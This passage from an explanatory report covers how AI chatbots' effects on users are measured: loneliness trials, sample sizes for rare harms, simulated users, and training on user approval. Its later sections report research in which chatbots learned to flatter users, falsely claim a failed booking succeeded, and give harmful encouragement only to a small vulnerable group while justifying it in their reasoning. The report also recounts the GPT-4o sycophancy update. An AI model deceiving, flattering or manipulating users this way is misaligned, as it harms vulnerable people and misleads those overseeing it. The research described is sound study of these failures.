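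Zhao and colleagues had planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times as large as the one they found during the break. They could still detect the smaller effect because they surveyed people up to five times, but its plausible range runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. Participants also knew that they had given up AI, and may have expected to feel better. Those in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the other group. This probably explains why 86% of them finished the main study, compared with 74% of the others. The result remained when the team adjusted for people who dropped out. I find it believable that a break from AI reduces loneliness a little, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact size.

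Smaller trials can miss effects like these. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The paper reports no overall effect on loneliness, but by the simple rule, a trial with about 90 people per group can detect only effects above 0.4 standard deviations.

Combining small trials doesn't always produce a precise estimate. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 95 people in the treatment groups and 95 in the control groups. Its estimate of the effect on loneliness ranges from a fall of 2.57 standard deviations to a rise of 1.23, which is too wide to show whether the agents reduce loneliness or increase it. The range is this wide mainly because the three trials had very different results.

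Cost is one reason these trials are small. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT paid each of 981 participants $100, or about $98,000 in total. At that rate, paying 1,600 people in each of two groups would cost $320,000. Companies can test retention on their own users for almost nothing, but they would have to survey people to measure loneliness or changes in belief.

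### What a year of surveys can't settle

People in these trials mostly used chatbots for minutes a day over a few weeks. Researchers usually have to survey existing users to study people who have relied on a companion for a year. A team at Stanford University and other institutions did this with users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters.

The first study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 users, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users, but people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall. The link between seeking companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbots heavily for that purpose or told them more about themselves.

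The researchers acknowledge that people who are already unhappy may be more likely to look for companionship from a chatbot. People with fewer close friends were more likely to use the chatbots this way, which fits that explanation. Chatbots could also make people unhappier by replacing time with friends. A larger survey wouldn't show which explanation is right.

A second survey of the same users can help a little because it shows what changed. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain so, and people who were using the chatbots more at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

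However, people's use at the start didn't directly predict their later well-being once the team accounted for their starting well-being and current use. The link was indirect, through current use, which the team measured at the same time as well-being, so the second survey doesn't show which affects the other. Someone who has lost friends during the year, for example, may be both unhappier and more attached to her chatbot. It's also hard to know whether the 63% of people who didn't answer again were doing better or worse.

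Two of the researchers are now looking for features of these conversations that might explain the correlation, with the aim of informing measures such as usage limits (Stanford University, 2026). Testing whether a limit helps would require assigning it to users at random. The surveys are still useful for deciding what to test, and they cover long, heavy use that would be difficult to assign ethically.

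### Rare harms

Suppose a company gives a new chatbot to 30,000 people and none of them has a mental-health crisis. It can't conclude that the chatbot never causes one. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases among 30,000 people would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 5%

If no cases appear among n users, we can rule out rates above about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30,000 users, that rules out only rates above about 1 in 10,000, so a service with 100 million users could still have nearly 10,000 cases.

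Most serious harms also happen to people who don't use the chatbot, so the company has to look for an increase. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of a crisis during the test and the new version raises this by a fifth, to 0.084%. The rule gives

n ≈ 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00014² ≈ 570,000 users per group

For rare outcomes, the rule amounts to waiting for a fixed number of cases. To detect a 20% rise, the company needs about 400 cases in the control group, however rare the harm is:

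| Share of users affected | Cases expected among 10,000 users | Users per group to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 39,600 |
| 0.07% | 7 | 570,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4 million |

With groups of 10,000, as in Chai's retention tests, the company would expect about 7 cases with the old version and 8.4 with the new one. Chance alone would usually produce a bigger gap. Even if the company found exactly 7 cases in each group and accurately reported "no significant increase in harm", the data would be consistent with a new version that nearly tripled the risk.

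The same test can clearly show a change in engagement. If a new version raises the share of users who return from 30% to 39%, fewer than 500 users per group are enough to detect it. The company would need more than a thousand times as many to detect the rise in crises. If it releases every version that improves engagement and shows no statistically significant harm, it will approve most versions that increase both engagement and crises. With 10 million users, the rise from 0.07% to 0.084% would mean 1,400 more people in crisis.

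These figures assume that the company recognises every case, which is unlikely if it relies on software to search conversations. Suppose the software catches every real crisis but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would then flag about 0.17% of users, most of them wrongly, and detecting the same rise would take about 1.4 million users per group. A crisis also won't appear in the logs if the user never mentions it or stops using the chatbot while it lasts.

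A small company may never have enough users. With 1,000 new users a day, it could fill two groups of 10,000 in 20 days, but two groups of 570,000 would take over three years. It could get an answer sooner by measuring a more common warning sign, such as messages about feeling hopeless. But a warning sign is another quick measure, and a change could make people mention hopelessness less without making crises rarer. Reading individual cases closely can also help, because even a single transcript in which the chatbot encourages someone to stop taking medication is alarming.

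Large companies have enough users to detect a 20% rise, but can still miss many smaller ones. Suppose a company makes 100 changes over several years, and each raises the rate of crises by 1%. Together, the changes would multiply the rate by 2.7, but detecting any one of them at a starting rate of 0.07% would take about 230 million users per group. The company could detect the combined rise by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the original version throughout. About 15,000 users in that group and as many on the latest version would be enough, because the two rates would be so far apart. However, the users on the original version would miss several years of real improvements, and the company would detect the rise only after its other users had received the harmful changes.

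## Can simulated people replace real ones?

A company that can't find 570,000 users for each group might simulate them instead. Language models can often guess what people would say, and a simulated answer costs far less than a real one. The models can be as good as human experts at forecasting which message will work best on average. They are much worse at predicting one person's answers, or the tiny effects that most A/B tests look for.

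Developers and researchers use language models in place of people in three main ways. An AI judge compares two answers, as a paid labeller would. A simulated user talks to a chatbot while developers train or test it. A digital twin imitates one particular person, using what that person has said.

### AI judges

To set up an AI judge, a developer gives a language model a question, two answers and instructions about what makes an answer good, then asks which is better. The judge can also score a single answer or a whole conversation. Developers train a reward model on these judgements or use the scores directly as the reward. These judgements can replace human data on average preferences, but a judge given no information about a user can't show what that particular user would prefer.

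A developer can collect a million AI judgements cheaply, but as with human comparisons, a larger number won't correct a bias they all share.

AI judges can still rank chatbots much as people do. WildBench, a test built from 1,024 real conversations, uses AI judges to check each answer against a list of about 11 points. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildBench scores closely track people's votes on Chatbot Arena (r² = 0.94).

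The judges were less reliable at estimating the size of an improvement. Suh and colleagues trained a new version of a chatbot, which the judges rated better than the original in 68% of WildBench conversations. People who talked to both versions preferred the new one only 58% of the time. The tasks were different, so the judges may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Simulated users

The simplest simulated user is a language model told to act like a human and given a goal, such as getting a text shortened. This requires no human data. Developers can make it more realistic by starting with a real user's first message, or by adding a personality such as "impatient". If they have records of real conversations, they can also train the model to write what users wrote. Simulated users could help with two of the three purposes, by giving a chatbot practice in pleasing the average user and by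 testing changes before release.

Suh and colleagues at Berkeley compared these methods by training copies of the same small chatbot, each with a different kind of simulated user. AI judges scored every conversation, so only the simulated user varied. The team then asked 283 people to compare the chatbots. People preferred the chatbot trained with a role-playing model to the original 51% of the time, which was not a detectable difference. They preferred the one trained with a model built from real users' messages 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points.

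On WildBench, giving the role-playing models real first messages or personalities helped, but chatbots that practised with them still did worse than the one that practised with the model trained on real messages. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, while using a larger model trained on real messages raised the chatbot's win rate over the original from 68% to 75%. The benefit of real messages was greatest for creative writing, role-play and editing. It wasn't statistically significant for mathematics or coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong whoever the user is.

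Role-playing models tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in customer-service tasks. AI agents completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people, but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information, put up with mistakes and never got properly frustrated. They also wrote too much. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15% of people's. A company that tested its agent this way would overestimate how well it handles customers who give little information, such as someone who only types "doesn't work".

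Simulated users are also too much alike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 of them on coding and writing tasks and found that they showed far less than the full range of real users' behaviour. The paper suggests combining simulators with complementary behaviour as a first step towards closing the gap.

### Models of particular people

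A digital twin could in principle predict one person's preferences. A large collection of twins could also stand in for the users in an experiment.

The best-known attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to resemble the population. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, first about their life story and then about their views on current issues. To simulate someone, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They compared its answers with the person's own answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

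People don't always give the same answers twice, so Park and colleagues had participants answer again two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by the person's consistency. Suppose Maria answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them the second time. If the model matches 68 of her original answers, its score is 68/80, or 85%. The real figures were similar, with the models matching 69% of answers and people matching 81% of their own.

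The 85% score measures the models' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the models got right. A model given only each person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%, so the interviews closed about half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

A model can also score above 100%, for the same reason that agreement between two people isn't the noise ceiling. If Maria gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, she will agree with herself 82% of the time when asked the same questions twice. A model that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time and score about 110% (90/82).

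The researchers have since revised the paper, using a newer language model and adding people's answers to other surveys. With both interviews and surveys, the models matched about 73% of people's answers, compared with 61% when given only demographics. People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. In five games where people decided how to share or invest real money, predictions from the interviews and surveys were no closer to people's choices than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. What people say about themselves evidently helps more in predicting their stated attitudes than in predicting what they do when money is at stake.

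### Digital twins in new studies

The General Social Survey covers topics that often come up in a conversation about someone's life. A team mostly at Columbia University ran a harder test, asking existing digital twins new questions. The twins came from a dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), in which 2,058 Americans each answered 500 questions, taking 2.4 hours on average. These twins had scored 88% by Park and colleagues' method in an earlier test.

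For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. For each outcome, the team divided the average gap between people's answers and their twins' answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one to get the accuracy. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

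| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (ordinary language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

With a person's 500 answers, the model was only 0.014 more accurate than with no information about them, and no more accurate than with 14 demographic facts, within the margin of error. The answers did help it tell people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model with their full answers might predict 3 and 5, which is also off by one point each time but puts them in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as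 that between height and intelligence.

The twins' average answers were also off, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers estimate that asking ten people would give an equally accurate average. Asking more people would improve that average, but adding more twins wouldn't correct an error they share.

The twins' responses varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or stronger political views. They also showed more knowledge of the subjects than the real people had, and less concern about technology. For example, they rated hiring by algorithm as more acceptable and online targeting as less intrusive. A company that used such twins to test a new AI product could easily get responses that are too favorable.

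*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated survey respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A developer who simulates a group's reactions may therefore get a stereotype of that group.

Park and colleagues' revised results are more encouraging. With demographics alone, their models agreed more with a generic model than with the real person, as Peng and colleagues had found. With interviews and surveys, they agreed more with the real person. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to the questions, since people's previous answers about attitudes are a good guide to their other attitudes. A better language model may have helped too, although Peng and colleagues tried several newer models and none beat GPT-4.1 overall.

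### Predicting average effects

A model can predict what happens on average without knowing much about any individual. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In a typical experiment, randomly chosen groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. The team had GPT-4 answer as various imaginary Americans after each message, and averaged the answers to predict the effect. Across 476 effects, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as good as people's forecasts.

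This correlation of 0.85 means that treatments with larger predicted effects usually had larger real ones. It doesn't conflict with the twins' 0.20, which means that people whose twins gave higher answers tended only slightly to give higher answers themselves. For example, GPT-4 could predict that a sad story will raise more money than a statistic without being able to predict who will donate.

The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), reports that the correlations stayed high for experiments that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from its training data. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, but similar to those of experts' pooled forecasts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology,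 notes that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, and that combining its forecasts with people's worked better than either alone. Such forecasts can also help someone choose harmful messages, and the researchers looked at whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to put people off COVID vaccines.

Other studies give a similar picture:

- In Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, GPT-4's forecasts for one large study had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.
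- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but had more trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.
- *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where an effect depends on a second factor.

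The poor result for interactions matters if a change helps most users but harms a few, because a simulation might predict the average effect correctly and miss the harm to those few.

Simulations also overestimate effects. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size in the *Nature* study, and Park and colleagues' best models overestimated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of about five. A developer who uses a simulation to plan a test may therefore recruit too few people. If the real effect is 0.1 standard deviations, the test needs about 1,600 people per group to detect it reliably. A developer whose simulation predicts 0.2 will recruit only 400 per group and have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the real effect.

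### Simulated A/B tests

Product changes are harder to simulate than social science experiments because their effects are usually much smaller and the competing versions are more alike. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska and Mansour, 2026) proposes using simulated users based on real behaviour to screen designs before a live test. In some systems, the simulated users browse a website. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a system that sent 1,000 simulated users to two versions of Amazon.com.

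*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), by two Amazon researchers, compares a language model's predictions with the real results of 67 past comparisons of marketing designs. For each comparison, the researchers gave the model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had been in the real test and asked whether each customer would click on each version.

The simulation picked the right direction 70% of the time. Always predicting that the new version would do better would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating the real test would have given the same direction only 69% of the time because the effects were small and the results noisy. The model also tended to predict improvements, which were more common. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% isn't clear evidence that the model could tell good changes from bad ones. When they used its predictions to decide whether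 to launch, keep testing or reject each change, the decisions matched the real ones 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The model's predicted effects were also several times too large. To correct this, the researchers had the model predict what customers had done before the test, which was already known, and adjusted its predictions to fit. In the 16 tests where they tried it, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, which makes the typical error about nine times smaller. Most of the real effects were small, though, so a forecast of no effect would also have had a small error. And if the model gives yes-or-no answers, this kind of correction shrinks the predicted effect without changing which version is predicted to do better.

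Hut and Masoero separate two sources of error. The first comes from simulating only some of the users, and it shrinks as the company simulates more. The second comes from the model's mistakes about how people behave, which simulating more users does not reduce. If a change raises clicks by half a point but the model predicts a rise of two points, simulating ten million users will give a precise but wrong estimate of two points.

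Randomisation can also fail inside a simulation. In a real experiment, a customer's income is the same whichever advert she sees. A language model has to generate the customer, and it may generate a richer one when the advert shows an expensive jacket. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that a simulated experiment is therefore an observational study. In its tests of chatbots, the simulated users answer questions about their income, education and religion, and the analysis adjusts for any differences between the groups.

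### Does simulation remove the need for human data?

On the optimistic view, people have to supply data only once. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first surveys, or about $63,000 in total, and can ask the models as many new questions as they like. Shorter interviews might do nearly as well, since cutting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Suh and colleagues used old conversations to improve their chatbot and needed new participants only to confirm the improvement. GPT-4's forecasts of new experiments needed no extra human data.

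Simulations may also improve as language models do. In 2025, Stanford University quoted one researcher, Anthis, as saying that another year of work could improve them substantially. But when Park and colleagues used interviews alone, their simulations' accuracy barely changed between the two versions of their paper, from 68.9% to 69.4%, even though the later version used a newer model. The comparison isn't exact, because people's own consistency also differed slightly between the versions. Most of the gain came from adding more human data, in the form of surveys.

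The opposing view is that simulation moves the need for human data from training to validation. A simulator might be good at one task and poor at another, and nobody can tell without checking it against people. Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how simulated twins of real people would behave, and the experts mostly failed. The twins strongly preferred the default option in a well-known experiment, as people do, but not in a new one. They had probably picked up the known result from published research. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a model can reproduce people's survey answers and still be wrong about what would change them.

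The evidence supports the optimists on rough forecasts of average effects, especially for choosing which ideas to test on real people. The second view is more convincing for individuals and small product changes. Checking any simulation also requires records from real people. Josef Brüderl of LMU Munich, quoted in taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, fears that simulated results will end up in the training data of later models, which will then produce more of them.

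*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) criticises the common practice of checking a simulation in one setting and trusting it in a related one. A safer method is to collect some human data in every study and use it to correct the simulation. Suppose a company simulates 10,000 of its users, and 70% of the simulated users prefer a new design. The company then asks 500 of the real users, and only 62% prefer it, compared with 70% of their simulated copies. It can then lower its estimate for the whole group by eight points.

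The better a simulation tracks differences between people, the more it can reduce the number of people a study needs. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software for dividing a budget between human and simulated answers. In the simplest case, with plenty of simulated answers, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. The same formula gives the reduction companies get from knowing users' past behaviour. A study that would have needed 1,000 people needs 190 if the correlation is 0.9, and 960 if it is 0.20, the twins' average.

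When a company validates a simulator of A/B tests, its sample size is the number of past experiments, not the number of people in them. It would need about 110 experiments to reliably distinguish a simulator that predicts the right direction 70% of the time from a rule that does so 57% of the time. Each experiment may have needed thousands of users, so the companies best able to check a simulator are those that already run many tests.

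Predictions about rare harms are the hardest to validate. To check a prediction that a new version of a chatbot will make mental-health crises more common, a company would need as many real users as it would to measure the rise directly. Simulated users can still help the company look for dangerous replies. It could run thousands of conversations in which a simulated user talks about stopping medication, and read the chatbot's replies. The simulated user doesn't have to be typical of real users, as long as some real user might say the same things.

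## What do systems learn when users' reactions are the reward?

Developers can avoid the errors of simulation by training on the reactions of real users. But a chatbot trained to win approval learns whatever behavior earns it, which with some users is flattery or encouragement to do something harmful. More reactions of the same kind don't correct this, and can even help the chatbot identify which users respond to flattery.

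### How approval becomes the target

Few replies get a thumbs-up or any other reaction, but a service with hundreds of millions of users still collects many reactions for free. The company can tune its chatbot towards replies that a reward model predicts people will like, then count reactions again to check whether the new version is better. If flattering replies get more approval than others, training makes them more common, even if nobody intended the chatbot to flatter people.

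Han and colleagues followed these steps at Meta, using the hearts that users attach to messages. In an A/B test, the version trained hardest on hearts got 28% more of them than a version trained without them. Since about one message in a thousand gets a heart, that is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Even so, the chatbot's tone became noticeably more bubbly. Too much training on hearts also produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The reward model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the data barely helped.

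Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training can turn a slight preference for it into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a mistaken view, and an untuned chatbot agrees half the time and corrects her half the time. Shown both answers, 55% of people prefer the one that agrees. The developer then tunes the chatbot to maximise

average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

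where β sets the penalty for drifting. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% preference is a gap in score of log(55/45), or 0.20. The best solution multiplies the starting odds of each answer by exp(score/β), so the odds of agreeing rise from even to (55/45)^(1/β):

| Penalty β | How often the tuned chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) amplifies sycophancy. It cites earlier evidence that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, and studies that found sycophancy in areas as different as medical advice and theorem proving.

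### Two feeds that look the same

What people do over a whole session might be no harder to manipulate than whether they press a button. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a person scrolling through a feed shows why. As before, q is the chance after each item that her reflective side still wants more, and p is the chance that the item hooks her impulsive side. Each item is worth v to her while her reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards. With every item, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

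On average, she wants 1/(1 − q) items and then sits through another p/(1 − p) because her impulsive side won't let her leave. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, and compare two feeds:

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| q (reflective interest) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| p (impulsive pull) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Items she wants | 10 | 5 |
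| Extra items she watches | 4 | 9 |
| Average session | 14 | 14 |
| Net benefit to her | 16 | 1 |

In this model, swapping p and q leaves the full distribution of session lengths unchanged, including the average and the shares of short and very long sessions. Even with a billion sessions from each feed, a company couldn't tell from their lengths which feed was good for people.

If the company makes feed B a little more gripping, her sessions lengthen to 15 items and her net benefit falls to zero. If the feed becomes any more gripping, she stops visiting. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, a pattern Kleinberg and colleagues compare to heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts.

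Real companies record much more than session length, and some of that data helps reveal the problem. Feed B gives people less reason to visit, so those with something better to do will tend to stay away, and the company can count them. But the company has to suspect the problem before it knows which numbers to compare.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

A chatbot that adapts to its users can also treat some of them worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model decided how those users would rate the replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

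They used four kinds of conversation:

- Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking that failed behind the scenes, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had succeeded.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
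- Users asked political questions that gave away their opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The team saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one that was more than three times as large.

Every simulated user in these first tests approved of the wrong things, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. These users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, because it could use any consistent difference to tell the groups apart.

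A simple example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 20% approve of harmful encouragement, while the vulnerable 2% have the opposite reactions. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 78.8% approval, which is the best it can do without telling the groups apart. If it can identify the vulnerable users, it can reach 80% by giving harmful encouragement only to them. An A/B test would show this as a gain of 1.2 percentage points, but on a service with 10 million users, 200,000 people would receive harmful encouragement.

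The team tried two ways to prevent the damage. Mixing in standard safety data did little for the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the chatbot's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer might have thought it had worked. The team also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

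Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the targeting, because the chatbot scored the same on them as the original model when 2% of the users in training were vulnerable. Its written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, because the chatbot nearly always used it to justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

No real users took part in the study, and the researchers chose situations in which bad advice earns approval. The study is good evidence of what training can do when some users approve of bad advice, but it doesn't measure how common those users are. Williams and colleagues explain that repeating it with real users would be very costly and possibly unethical. The closest human evidence they cite is a study by Wen and others (2024), in which training on people's feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotators should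 be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misalignment in a related setting, where language models compete for an audience.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI later withdrew, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

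The new version did well in the usual tests before release, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

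A larger A/B test would probably have given the same answer with more confidence, because the test measured whether users liked the model, and they did. The evidence that thumbs data caused the problem is weaker. OpenAI called that explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison that tests each change separately.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial that users could choose to join. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

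Many people remained fond of GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew the update. The company removed the model in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers when users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that some of these subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers.

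That 0.1% is low partly because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and given ChatGPT's size, it may still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Their protests show a strong preference but can't show whether the model was good for them. In the UK trial of warm and cold chatbots, some people came to miss the chatbot more even as they liked it less.

### How people rate conversations that may harm them

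Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has data on how real users rate potentially harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot or write every message she sends to her partner.

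Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of each case in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to lead users to form false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to adopt value judgements that weren't their own, and 1 in 6,000 to act against their values. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for false beliefs would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe case of at least one kind.

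These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that often confused "mild" with "moderate" could still score above 95%.

The team analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, people who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with regret, gave below-average ratings. But people who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, a person who now believes in a plot may see nothing to complain about and be grateful to the chatbot for confirming it.

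The ratings don't prove that disempowering replies cause approval, because few users rate anything and the data don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask a chatbot to tell them what to do may be easier to please. Anthropic also stresses that most of these users asked for verdicts and scripts, so Claude was usually doing what they asked rather than pushing them.

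The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, while Anthropic says sycophancy has declined over successive models. Both can be true if people are bringing more personal problems to Claude, or if different people now rate their conversations.

Flattery can also harm people who aren't in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others (2025), which found that people in real disputes became less willing to make up after talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

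### Two kinds of error

As with AI judges that share a bias, more data reduces the error due to chance but not the error of measuring the wrong thing. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A when they first read it, but only 40% would still choose it a week later, and the developer cares about the second figure. First impressions are then wrong by 15 points before chance plays any part. With n answers, the typical error in points is

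√(15² + 50²/n)

because chance typically shifts a percentage near 50% by about 50/√n points. With 100 first impressions, the error is 15.8 points. With 10,000, it is 15.0. A hundred people asked a week later would give an estimate with a typical error of only 5 points, which is better than any number of first impressions.

Some apparent flattery comes from too little data. A reward model that can't detect factual mistakes will give a high score to a fluent answer that repeats the user's error. Wang and colleagues' larger models got better at detecting such mistakes with more forum data. But if people prefer agreement even when they can see that it is wrong, more comparisons only train the reward model to match that preference more precisely. A bigger service can make the problem worse, because it collects enough ratings from small groups for a chatbot to learn how to get high ratings from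 each one.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because comparisons don't separate better answers from more agreeable ones. It favours training on what a model must not do. The claim is right if more data means asking the same people the same question more often. It is too strong if it covers every kind of comparison, since a labeller who knows the correct answer can rate a flattering one lower.

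Sharma and colleagues' test of a reward model supports this middle position. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Picking the answers that scored best on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. Carefully chosen training data seems to have removed most of the bias towards such answers that users' own ratings would have introduced, but it didn't create a bias against them.

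### Asking later, asking differently and optimising less

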